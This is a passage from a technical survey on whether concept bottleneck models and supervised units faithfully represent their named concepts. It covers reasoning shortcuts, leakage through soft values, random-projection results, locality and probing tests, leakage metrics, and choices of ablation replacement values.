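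They concluded that the training must also favour one function over others that fit equally well. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers one such preference, a reward for answers that vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to pick a scenario consistent with the footage, so its answers vary a great deal without translating what the state represents.

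This is a worst-case argument, because Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one conceivable situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They say it isn't obvious which function training would find, and that translation might well be the most natural way to answer. Their argument therefore shows that agreement cannot prove the unit has the right meaning, but gives no estimate of how often it will have the wrong one. The risk is probably small for black wings, because people can usually check them in the photograph. It is greater for concepts that people can't check on the inputs where the answer matters most.

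### Counting the wrong readings

In simpler settings, one can count how many functions fit. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a neural network extracts concepts from the input and a known rule computes the output from them. Training usually supplies labels only for the output. A reasoning shortcut is a mapping from inputs to concepts that fits the training outputs as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

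Suppose a network must read pictures of digits, and the rule adds the two digits it reads. The training data contain only two kinds of sum: a picture of 1 and a picture of 3, with output 4, and a picture of 3 and a picture of 5, with output 8. If the network applies one digit reader to both pictures, these five readings fit the data perfectly:

| Picture of 1 | Picture of 3 | Picture of 5 |
|---|---|---|
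| 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

More copies of the same two sums would not help. If the network must also predict the products, 3 and 15, only the correct row remains. Labelling the pictures of 3 as "3" would also be enough, since the sums then determine the other two digits.

Marconato and colleagues prove a general version of this count. Let g be the true concept values, α(g) the values the network reads, and β the rule. The number of deterministic readings that fit is the number of functions α for which

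β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The proof assumes that the true concepts and irrelevant style, such as handwriting, together determine the input and can be recovered from it. It also assumes that the concepts determine the output. Each additional task adds an equation that α must satisfy. Labelling concept i adds the requirement αᵢ(g) = gᵢ. If people label every concept, and the labelled data cover every possible combination of concept values, then α must be the identity, which is the true reading.

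That result is about as close as this theory comes to showing that concept labels determine meaning, but its condition is very demanding. With 112 yes-or-no attributes there are about 5 × 10³³ combinations, and the bird data, with one set of labels per species, cover at most 200 of them. The theorem does not determine what the black-wings unit would output for a bird with a crow's beak and white wings.

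Seeing every combination is also not enough without concept labels. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a network that reads three bits and outputs their parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. For each of the eight inputs, four readings have the right parity, so 4⁸ = 65,536 functions fit the complete data. Restricting the network can help more than adding data here. If it must read all three bits in the same way, only the true reading fits. Swapping 0s and 1s no longer works, because flipping three bits always changes the parity.

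In the researchers' experiments with complete data, all the near-optimal models learned shortcuts on the parity task, and 83% to 100% did so on digit addition, depending on the method. When the researchers made the networks read each concept separately, none learned shortcuts.

The shortcuts returned when the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. All three methods had an F1 (a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false detections) between 85 and 99 for the sums, but below 1 for the digits. Adding concept labels raised the digit F1 to 21.5 for one method and left it below 1 for the other two. Adding both concept labels and a penalty for neglecting some digits raised it to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6 for the three methods. On another dataset, every method scored at least 98 when it learned sums and products together.

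For driving scenes with 21 concepts, concept labels raised the concept F1 from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the F1 for the driving decision from 71.4 to 68.2. Some of the labels needed for left turns were wrong, and the network copied those errors.

A shortcut can be harmless until someone reuses the concepts. In Marconato and colleagues' example, a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It can stop whenever it should while classifying pedestrians as red lights. If engineers use the same concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might also ignore pedestrians.

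A concept bottleneck model learns the rule as well as the concepts, which allows more shortcuts. For example, the units for wing colour and size could swap, along with their weights in the label predictor, without changing any output. Concept labels for both units rule this out. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 result showing that if training such a model leaves no deterministic shortcuts, then no shortcuts of any kind remain and the concepts can be identified from the data.

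The same source reports that van Krieken and colleagues (2025) found one reason models can't always show this ambiguity. Suppose the parity of two bits is odd. The readings (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both possible, and an uncertain model should give each a probability of one half. But many models treat the bits as independent. If each bit has a probability of one half of being 1, the impossible readings (0, 0) and (1, 1) together also get a probability of one half. To fit the output, such a model has to put all its probability on one reading, with no evidence for it.

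### Accurate outputs from random concepts

When designers have no true concept labels for the task's images, they often judge a model by its task accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a label predictor can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. Their argument concerns post-hoc models, which project a frozen network's activations onto concept directions.

Let a be the list of d activations for an image, and let the original classifier compute its class scores as Wa. Assume that the activations all lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, so that a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix whose columns are a basis for the subspace. Now choose K directions at random and stack them as the rows of a matrix P. The "concept" values are

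c = Pa = PUz

If K is at least m, then PU has full column rank with probability 1, which means that no two lists z produce the same c. The pseudoinverse, written †, therefore recovers z from c:

z = (PU)†c, so a = U(PU)†c

A label predictor with weights WU(PU)† then rebuilds the activations from the random values and classifies the rebuilt activations. Its output is WU(PU)†c = Wa, which exactly matches the original scores. The result also holds if each value goes through an invertible function such as tanh, as long as the predictor can undo it.

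For example, suppose m = 2 and two arbitrary directions give the values c₁ = z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − 2z₂. Then z₁ = (2c₁ + c₂)/3 and z₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/3. If the original crow score is 3z₁ − z₂, the new predictor can compute it as (5c₁ + 4c₂)/3. Someone could name the two values "black wings" and "large bird" and report that black wings have a weight of 1.67 in the crow score. The weight would be correct and the outputs would match the original network's perfectly, even though the names are meaningless.

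Real activations probably don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument to curved surfaces, using a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how well random projections preserve distances. The number of random directions needed grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d. A flexible enough label predictor could then approximately undo the projection. This assumes that activations lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, which has empirical support but may not always hold.

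They tested random directions on photographs of birds, two collections of everyday images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and artificial shapes. As they added directions, task accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the activations with less error. On CIFAR-100, models with named concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones. Task accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that the concepts match their names.

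Random directions would fail a test of concept accuracy, so the experiment doesn't discredit agreement with labels. The algebra is more worrying because it requires PU to have full column rank but doesn't require the directions to be random. The predictor could rebuild the activations just as well from directions that matched every concept label, if there were enough of them and it received their unrounded values. In line with this, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained one model on the task's own images, reached 100% concept accuracy, and still found that its label predictor exploited leaked information.

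### When the labels come from somewhere else

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a projection faithful if it has the lowest possible expected error against the true concepts on the task's own inputs. This covers only part of what Madsen and colleagues mean by semantic faithfulness, because a projection can meet the definition and still leak. A projection can also fail to meet the definition when its designers learn the concepts from a different collection of images.

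Using a theorem about learning from one set of data and applying the result to another, Schmalwasser and colleagues bound the damage:

error on the task's images ≤ error on the concept images + D/2 + sampling term + λ

The sampling term allows for a finite amount of data. λ is the lowest combined error any single projection could have on both collections, and they treat it as negligible, assuming that "striped" means the same thing in both. D measures how much the network's representations of the two collections differ. They estimate it by training a classifier to tell the collections apart and computing D ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. D is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it never makes a mistake. When D is 2, D/2 is 1, which is already the largest error a value between 0 and 1 can have, so the bound guarantees something only when the representations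 are similar.

D was a good warning sign of lost accuracy. Across pairs of image sets, its correlation with the loss was above 0.9 for the shapes and above 0.85 for the birds and Broden, the auxiliary dataset. Estimating D requires no concept labels for the task's images.

Accuracy alone can be misleading, even when it is measured against true concept labels for the task's images. In the shapes experiment, Schmalwasser and colleagues learned one set of concept directions from images in which every object had the concept, and another from images in which at least one object did. On single-object test images, concept accuracy was 70% for the first set and 89% for the second. But when they applied the correct rule for assigning classes, class accuracy was 99% for the first set and 85% for the second. This is probably because the first set's directions were close to the true ones, with a cosine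 similarity of 0.97, but its cut-off between "present" and "absent" was in the wrong place.

Wrong labels are a separate problem. Let c* be the true concept value, c̃ the label supplied by a vision-language model, and ĉ the projection's prediction. When a linear projection reaches the optimum for a standard loss, its errors against the supplied labels average to zero when multiplied by any activation:

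E[(ĉ − c̃)a] = 0

It follows that

E[(ĉ − c*)a] = E[(c̃ − c*)a]

The projection is also optimal for the true labels only if the right-hand side is zero. It is zero when the labels are correct, or when their errors are not systematically related to the activations. The labeller that reports a boat wherever there is water violates this condition, because its errors vary with any activations that respond to water.

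Strictly, random label flips also violate the equation, though Schmalwasser and colleagues present random mistakes as the harmless case. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the best prediction becomes 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. Both are on the correct side of 0.5, which probably explains why the flips reduced concept accuracy so little.

The vision-language models did worse on the artificial shapes. With labels from one called DINOv3, concept accuracy was 58%, and the correct rule assigned 78% of images to the right class. With Grounding DINO, which locates objects from text descriptions, concept accuracy was 85%, but the correct rule classified only 4% of images correctly, compared with 2.8% for guessing. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, and a unit that nearly always outputs "absent" can be accurate on average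 but useless. As before, the learned label predictors were nearly perfect, so their accuracy did not reveal the failure.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking sources of labels by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. But in their own results, Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), and its units still did worst under the correct rule. The size of the errors also matters, and measuring either the size or the correlation requires the true labels. All three models also made systematic errors on the 50 bird concepts the researchers checked, so the problem isn't confined to artificial images.

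### What the best possible unit would hold

Under favourable assumptions, concept training does have a well-defined target. Suppose the labels are correct, the training images come from the same distribution as the task's images, the encoder is flexible enough, and there are enough data. Minimising the usual concept loss then drives the unit towards

P(C = 1 | X = x)

the probability that the concept is present, given the whole input. This guarantees that the unit will be as accurate as possible, on average, on new inputs from that distribution.

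The guarantee allows the unit to use evidence from outside the relevant part of the photograph. If a crow faces the camera with its wings hidden, its beak is good evidence that the wings are black, and the best possible unit will use it. Penalising the unit for using beaks as evidence would therefore make it less accurate on ordinary photographs, but might make it more reliable on a bird with an unusual combination of features.

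An ideal soft unit can also leak. If blackbirds tend to appear in shade, their wing colour will be harder to see, so the correct probability of black wings will tend to be lower for blackbirds than for crows. Rounding would remove that difference, but it would also hide the unit's uncertainty.

None of these guarantees requires the label predictor to use the unit's value.

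## Probing tests: what a supervised unit responds to and what it carries

Researchers usually apply a probe to a network trained for another purpose. If the probe recovers wing colour from the activations, the result is informative because the network was not trained to identify wing colour. A supervised unit, however, is already a probe. Its last step turns a weighted sum of the preceding layer's values into a probability, as a small classifier for black wings would, and the concept loss has adjusted all the earlier layers to make that probability more accurate. If the unit then gets most familiar birds right, that shows little more than that the optimisation worked.

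More informative tests measure properties that the concept loss didn't train directly. A researcher can alter the photograph outside the wing and see whether the black-wings unit's value changes, or train a second classifier to predict something other than wing colour from the unit's exact value. They can also search the rest of the network for a second copy of the concept.

### Which pixels move the unit

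A saliency map scores each pixel of a photograph by how much a unit's value depends on it. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the value would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, changes it step by step into the photograph, and adds up the gradients along the way.

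In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues applied all three methods to bird models. They used training photographs on which both a joint and an independent model had predicted the concept correctly. For wing pattern, Integrated Gradients highlighted the entire bird in both models. For leg colour, none of the three methods picked out the leg.

The independent model's failure is more interesting because no gradient from the species loss reached its units. A likely cause is the species-level labels, which a network can match by recognising the species from any cue.

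These maps are fairly weak evidence, though. Margeloiu and colleagues compared them by eye, without measuring how much of each map fell on the wing, and suspected that existing saliency methods were poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Gradients also miss backup cues. Suppose a unit responds to the stronger of two cues, the wing or the beak. If the wing evidence is stronger, a small change to the beak has no effect, so a gradient map leaves the beak blank, even though the unit would rely on the beak in a photograph that hides the wings.

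Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, edited the images instead. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that settles its value, such as the pixels of the tail for "red tail". They keep that region fixed and search for the change elsewhere that moves the unit most. Averaged over k concepts, the score for an image x is

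(1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|

where the maximum is over all images x′ that match x inside region j. A model whose units respond only to their own regions scores 0. If outside changes can push every unit from one extreme to the other, the score is close to 1. The researchers call this "locality leakage", but it concerns what the unit responds to in the image, so it is different from leakage in the sense of extra information in the unit's value.

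The test used artificial images of one, two, four or eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The concepts in different regions were independent, so using pixels outside its own region would not help even the best possible unit. Yet for every model tested, changes to irrelevant pixels could alter concept predictions in at least 40% of cases.

Deeper encoders generally did worse, and so did models trained on images with more shapes. Concept embedding models and a variant that represents uncertainty about each concept also scored high, comparable to an ordinary model with a four-layer encoder. Several known methods for making networks more robust didn't solve the problem.

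The search allows changes of any size, so some of the edited images may be nothing like the training images. Raman and colleagues report that limited changes can also alter the predictions. But the 40% figure describes how easily someone could manipulate the units on purpose, not how often irrelevant pixels cause wrong predictions on ordinary images.

Raman and colleagues mask regions of real photographs. Masking the wing should change the wing unit a lot, while masking the region of an unrelated concept should change it very little. They conclude that popular architectures may lack this locality, especially with complex models or datasets. They also prove that when concepts are strongly correlated in the data, a model can be accurate without using the right regions.

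Another test compares images that share a concept but differ in other ways, and records the largest difference in the unit's value. If the value were 0.97 for a crow and 0.91 for a blackbird, the difference would be 0.06. This test needs closely matched images, which are hard to find among photographs.

### The parity experiment

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that a unit needs to learn little before it leaks. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, using equal numbers of each from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the training and test images contained no 4s or 5s.

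Both concept labels were therefore 0 for every image and carried no information. A unit that always output a number near 0 would agree with them perfectly. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the model sequentially, so the task loss never reached the encoder. A label predictor given the true concept labels could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%, but the one given the units' values reached 69% on the test images.

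This was possible because the units never output exactly 0, and their small outputs varied with the image. One image might get 0.003 and another 0.0004. The "4" unit was never trained on images of a 4, so these differences can't reflect a learned resemblance to that digit. They came from whatever features the encoder happened to use while pushing its outputs towards 0.

Some of those features were useful for the task. Mahinpei and colleagues found the direction in pixel space along which the images varied most. An image's position along this direction alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. The values of the "4" and "5" units had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with that position, so each unit carried imprecise information about a general property of the images.

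*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) repeated the test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Its label predictor looked up the three training images with the most similar concept values, so the result did not depend on whether a second neural network had trained properly. Accuracy was 67.3% with soft values and 50.5% with hard ones.

The same paper also reports the test with all ten digits present. Knowing whether a digit is a 3 or a 4 reveals its parity for about a fifth of the images, and the rest must be guessed, so the labels allow an accuracy of about 60%. Hard values gave 59.6% and soft values 64.2%. The advantage of soft values was therefore less than 5 points, compared with about 17 when the labels carried no information. The parity experiment shows that leakage can occur without any pressure from the task, but its 19-point effect is probably not typical.

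The accuracy gap between soft and hard values can also exaggerate the problem. The same researchers built an artificial dataset in which two groups of points overlapped so completely that nobody could tell which concept value was right, and those uncertain points formed one of the two output classes. A well-calibrated unit should output about 0.5 for them, which the label predictor can use to identify their class. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft values and 51.9% with hard values. Much of this difference comes from useful information about uncertainty, although the strict definition of leakage may count that information too.

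To separate the two, the researchers ran the encoder many times with random hidden units switched off, rounded each result and averaged the rounded values. The average shows how often the rounded output changes between runs but discards fine differences within each run. It scored 95.2% on the overlapping points, so it still carried the uncertainty. On the digits with 3 and 4 missing it scored only 50.2%, and the advantage there disappeared.

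### Concepts with no meaning

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts. They used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and counted an image as having a concept if a random weighted sum of its pixels fell below a random cut-off. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs at telling odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
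| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%. As with Schmalwasser and colleagues' random projections, good task accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

The first column is the basis for the warning in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* that even hard values leak. This case doesn't quite fit the definition of task leakage, because the labels themselves, 100 random yes-or-no facts about an image, contain a lot of information about the digit. The result is just as bad for someone who reads the explanation, but the designers would need better concepts, because removing leakage from the units would not help.

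Accuracy also depends on the form of the units' outputs. Mahinpei and colleagues built a small artificial task with three mutually exclusive concepts, where the true concept labels allowed 74.5% accuracy. Sequentially trained units raised accuracy to 95.9% when their outputs could be any number, and to 89.5% when the outputs had to lie between 0 and 1. The researchers attribute the drop to squeezing the values into that range, which they say distorts the data and makes the task harder to learn.

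### When the task loss reaches the units

Joint training also rewards leakage directly. To measure the effect, Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with a single supervised unit on the knee x-rays, once for each of the ten clinical features. They compared these models with a predictor given the true label for the same feature. The table shows root mean squared errors for the arthritis grade, with the ten single-feature results averaged.

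| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true labels | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Removing nine of the ten clinical concepts hardly increased the joint model's error. With only the tenth, its error was 0.44, about the same as that of Koh and colleagues' ordinary network with no bottleneck. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true label for that concept alone gave an error of 0.80. The unit named after the concept was evidently predicting the grade itself.

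The sequential model had a lower error than the predictor with true labels for nine of the ten features and tied on the other, though the average gap is small and Margeloiu and colleagues describe the two as similar. Given the parity experiment, the lower error looks like mild leakage, although a soft value can also help by encoding uncertainty about the feature.

In a toy task by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct output was 1 if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. The concepts were "x is positive", "y is positive" and "z is positive", but one jointly trained model had units only for x and y. These two concepts determine the output when x and y have the same sign, but otherwise it depends on z, so their true labels allow at most 75% accuracy. The model exceeded 90% whenever the weight on the concept loss was 0.1 or lower.

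To find the missing information, they used the AUC to measure how well each unit's value ranked examples by the sign of z. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The units for x and y had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98 for their own concepts and about 0.75 for z, which means that information about the third concept was spread across both units.

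Leakage also distorts explanations based on the label predictor's weights. In the toy task, x appeared more important to the output than it was. Margeloiu and colleagues measured how much each bird concept contributed to species predictions in the sequential and joint models, and compared these contributions with those in a predictor that used the true labels. The agreement, measured by R² (1 is a perfect match), was 0.47 for the sequential model and only 0.24 for the joint one, so a person who read the joint model's weights as facts about birds would often be wrong.

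### Scoring leakage

If the units predict the task output better than the true labels do, that is a clear sign of leakage. But when the labels already determine the output, as they do for the birds, nothing can predict it better, so this test can't detect leakage. A more general score has to compare the information in the units with the information in the labels.

Parisini and colleagues make this comparison one unit at a time with their task score. They report that their scores strongly predict how models behave under interventions, and that concept embedding models leak substantially regardless of hyperparameters.

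Debole and colleagues score the whole set of units together. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the correct output, starting with the weakest. They then train one linear classifier on the first ℓ units and another on the first ℓ true labels. The difference between their F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, is

gap(ℓ) = F1 from units − F1 from labels

and after repeating this for every ℓ from 1 to k, they compute

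LEAK = Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0) / (k × Z)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 from the labels, so the highest possible score is 1. As an example, take two concepts. The weaker label alone gives an F1 of 0.5, and both labels together give 0.9. The units give 0.7 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, Z is 0.3, and LEAK is 0.2/(2 × 0.3), or about 0.33. The idea is that nearly irrelevant concepts should predict the output badly, so a good prediction from their units is suspicious.

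Debole and colleagues applied this to five kinds of model. One was a standard concept bottleneck model with expert labels, two (LaBo and the label-free model) relied on CLIP, and two learned from labels supplied by Grounding DINO and by LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. In the table, the task F1 is in brackets after each LEAK score.

| Model | Artificial 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
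|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.18 (0.99) | 0.41 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.69) |
| LaBo | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.42 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.27) |
| Label-free | 0.64 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.99) | 0.01 (0.68) |
| Grounding DINO labels | 0.06 (0.52) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.02 (0.60) |
| LLaVA labels | 0.14 (0.54) | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.02 (0.66) |

No design was worst on every dataset. The model with Grounding DINO labels leaked least on the shapes and nearly the most on the faces. Its score of 0.06 on the shapes is weak evidence in its favor, because its task predictions there were close to random and a unit that has learned little has little information to leak.

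The bird scores are low for another reason. True bird labels identify the species, so units can beat them only when the classifier has few concepts to work with. The expert-labelled model's units did beat them in that setting, and Debole and colleagues found that a few concepts held much of the model's species information. The model with the best labels therefore had the highest leakage score on birds. This ranking seems to reflect how leakage is measured more than which model a careful user should prefer.

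The face data give a cleaner test. Classifiers had to predict the gender label from 39 other attributes. Even when they could use all 39, they did better with any model's units than with the true labels, so the units must have carried information that none of the labels contained. In the expert-labelled model, the units for "big lips" and "bald" added most of the leakage.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) extends the measurements to text. Its joint model sorted news articles into categories from an abstract and a photograph with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck. Measured with Parisini and colleagues' task score, units that predicted their concepts poorly had more leakage than units with average or high accuracy. Units with more task leakage also tended to share more unintended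 information with other units.

This seems to conflict with Debole and colleagues' finding that concept accuracy and quality are not strongly correlated. Both results could be true, though, because Moreau and colleagues compared units within jointly trained models of one design, while Debole and colleagues compared designs whose labels came from different sources.

### How the scores can miss leakage

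Scores with the same name may not be comparable. To calculate inter-concept leakage, Parisini and colleagues divide by the entropies before subtracting, while Moreau and colleagues subtract first and then divide by the units' entropies. Suppose the labels "black wings" and "black tail" always occur together and carry 1 bit each, and both units output the same four-level value, which carries 2 bits. Parisini and colleagues' formula gives 2/2 − 1/1 = 0, while Moreau and colleagues' gives (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

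Estimating the information is a harder problem. To use the score in training, Moreau and colleagues need an estimate that changes smoothly with the units' values. They place a small bell curve over each observed value and add the curves up to approximate the distribution. The width of each curve is

σ = 1.06 × (standard deviation of the values) × N^(−1/5)

for N examples. Consider the four species from the earlier example, whose units output 0.97, 0.91, 0.08 and 0.03. With 1,000 examples, σ is about 0.12. Crows and blackbirds differ by only 0.06, so their curves overlap almost completely and the estimate would miss most of the leakage. If the unit passes on logits instead, σ is about 0.8 and the difference is about 1.2, which is easier to detect. The true information is the same in both cases, but the estimate depends on the scale.

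Scoring units one at a time can also miss leakage that appears only when units are combined. For example, two units might each match their labels but also encode a hidden bit in tiny differences between their values, with the output being 1 when exactly one of the hidden bits is 1. Neither bit alone carries information about the output, so both units get a task leakage score of 0, even though together they determine the output. Debole and colleagues' score evaluates units together, but its classifiers are linear and could miss this leakage too. A more flexible classifier would probably detect it.

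Moreau and colleagues added a penalty for task leakage to the training loss. The penalty is the squared difference between the estimated information a unit carries about the output and the information its label carries, so it also rises when a unit carries too little. They report that their method had the best balance of task accuracy, concept detection and low leakage among those they compared.

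Training a model to lower a leakage score is sensible, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of low leakage. Concept accuracy is weak evidence about a supervised unit for the same reason. A separate test that uses a different estimator and examines several units at once would be more convincing.

### Finding the concept outside its unit

A unit can predict its concept perfectly while other parts of the network also encode that concept. Mahinpei and colleagues found this to a small degree in their toy task, even with a unit for each of the three concepts. Each unit predicted its own concept with an AUC above 0.999, but also predicted each of the others with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67. The concepts were independent, so a unit that encoded only its own would have scored about 0.5 on the others.

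They also gave the model with two labelled concepts a spare, unlabelled unit, hoping it would represent the missing concept z. The labelled units still had AUCs of about 0.68 and 0.69 for z. The spare unit's AUC for z averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, and they concluded that it did not consistently align with z.

The average AUC can be misleading because a unit with an AUC of 0, which ranks every example in exactly the reverse order, is as informative as one with an AUC of 1. Since AUCs must lie between 0 and 1, a spread of 0.4 around a mean of 0.4 requires many runs near one end or the other. The spare unit probably encoded z in many runs, sometimes with the sign reversed. If so, the labelled units kept leaking the concept even though the spare unit had taken it up, which is a worse result for side channels than if the spare unit had learned nothing.

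Decorrelating units does not keep concepts separate either. Concept whitening decorrelates a layer's features and rotates them so that each labelled concept lines up with one feature. Mahinpei and colleagues used it on the task of deciding whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned features with "is a 1" and "is a 2" but not with "is a 3". The features passed the method's own purity checks, but a classifier could recover any of the three concepts from any of the features.

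They give two reasons: the purity checks reduce each feature's many values to a single number, and uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if v is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then v and v² are uncorrelated, even though v determines v².

Debole and colleagues measure the same kind of mixing by training a classifier to predict every true concept from the units and recording how much each unit contributes to each prediction. A unit that helps predict only one concept gets a disentanglement score of 1. With four concepts, a unit that contributes equally to two of them gets 0.5, and one that contributes equally to all four gets 0. The expert-labelled models averaged 0.99 on the shapes, 0.74 on the faces and 0.75 on the birds. Models with labels from vision-language models scored between 0.18 and 0.60.

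A low score can result from correlations between concepts in the world rather than from a flaw in the units. If "bald" and "beard" go together among the celebrities, for example, even a perfect unit for one helps to predict the other. To allow for this, Debole and colleagues use a second score that compares the pattern among the units with the pattern among the true labels. The expert-labelled models had the lowest impurity on this score too.

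### What a successful probe might have learned by itself

If a probe finds wing colour outside the black-wings unit, the network may have stored wing colour there, or the probe may have learned to work it out from other information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Their example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

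The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising which word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% is weak evidence about how the activations represent grammar. "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) found that popular probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, were not very selective. Linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer.

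The idea applies worryingly well to the birds. A coin toss could assign each of the 200 species a random "concept" label, shared by all photographs of that species. Koh and colleagues' standard network named the right species 82.5% of the time. If it gave each photograph the label of the species it predicted, it would match the random label whenever the species was right and about half the time otherwise, for about 91% accuracy even on new photographs.

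The real bird concepts also have one label per species, and the supervised units matched them about 97% of the time, compared with 91% in the control. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because most real attributes are absent from most birds and similar species share many of them. Still, the control result makes 97% much less impressive. A fair test of the black-wings unit would use species left out of training, or individual birds whose wings are unusual for their species.

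Even a selective probe can find information that the network does not need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) showed that models that judge whether one sentence follows from another can encode linguistic properties they do not need for that task. Much of this information came from the pretrained word representations the models started with. In separate artificial tasks, probes recovered properties from the models with accuracy well above chance, even when those properties varied as random noise.

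Even if a probe recovers wing colour from a side channel, the label predictor may not use that copy. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a more flexible probe might recover it.

Suppose the black-wings unit does well on all of these tests. Its value doesn't change with the beak, even on birds with unusual combinations of features. Several kinds of classifier, given the unit's exact value and combinations of units, recover no more information than the labels contain. These results would rule out a unit that responds to beaks, and any leakage large enough for those classifiers to detect. They would be good evidence for semantic faithfulness on the kinds of images tested.

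It would be no evidence for causal faithfulness, because a unit in Koh and colleagues' separate concept branch could pass all the same tests.

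## Ablation tests: what happens when the unit or its bypass is removed

A direct way to test whether a network uses its black-wings unit is to remove the unit and see whether the species predictions change. In Koh and colleagues' two-branch network, the predictions wouldn't change, however accurate the unit was.

Removing the unit tests whether it is necessary. Keeping the supervised units and removing everything else tests whether they are sufficient. If a side channel also computes the same attributes, the supervised units may be sufficient without being necessary. If the output depends on both wing colour and an unlabelled cue such as habitat, they are necessary but not sufficient. In a strict concept bottleneck model, the units are sufficient by construction because the label predictor receives nothing else, but any one of them may still be unnecessary.

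### Choosing a replacement value

The next layer requires a number from every unit, so researchers overwrite the unit's value instead of deleting it. The value they choose affects the result.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but its meaning depends on the unit. For a hard unit, it means "the wings are not black", which is a claim about the bird rather than an absence of information. For a unit that outputs a logit, it means a probability of 0.5. Units elsewhere in a network may never output zero. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 6 on every photograph, and the next layer adds twice that value to the crow score. The unit carries no information about the photograph, but setting it to zero lowers every crow score by 12. Training fitted the other weights around that constant, so many predictions will probably go wrong, and a researcher could easily conclude that the unit encodes something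 important.

Replacing the unit with its average value avoids this, because the average of a constant 6 is 6. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses averages in a language model for a similar reason. Averaging over prompts for one task keeps the grammar that the prompts share and erases what differs. But the average can be an unfamiliar value. If a unit outputs 0.97 for half the photographs and 0.03 for the rest, its average is 0.5, and a label predictor with several layers may respond to 0.5 in ways it did not learn in training.

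Resampling replaces the unit's value with the value it takes on another photograph, chosen at random. Each replacement value comes from a real photograph, but its combination with the other units' values may be new, such as a crow's wings with a swan's body. Results vary from one draw to the next, so researchers average them over many draws.

### When a second copy hides the first

Suppose a network has two copies of "has black wings", A in the supervised unit and B in a side channel, and it outputs "crow" when the larger of the two exceeds 0.5. A and B are both 0.95 for crows and 0.03 for swans, and the data contain equal numbers of crows and swans.

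| Change to the network | Crow photographs | Swan photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | max(0.95, 0.95) = 0.95, "crow" | max(0.03, 0.03) = 0.03, "not crow" |
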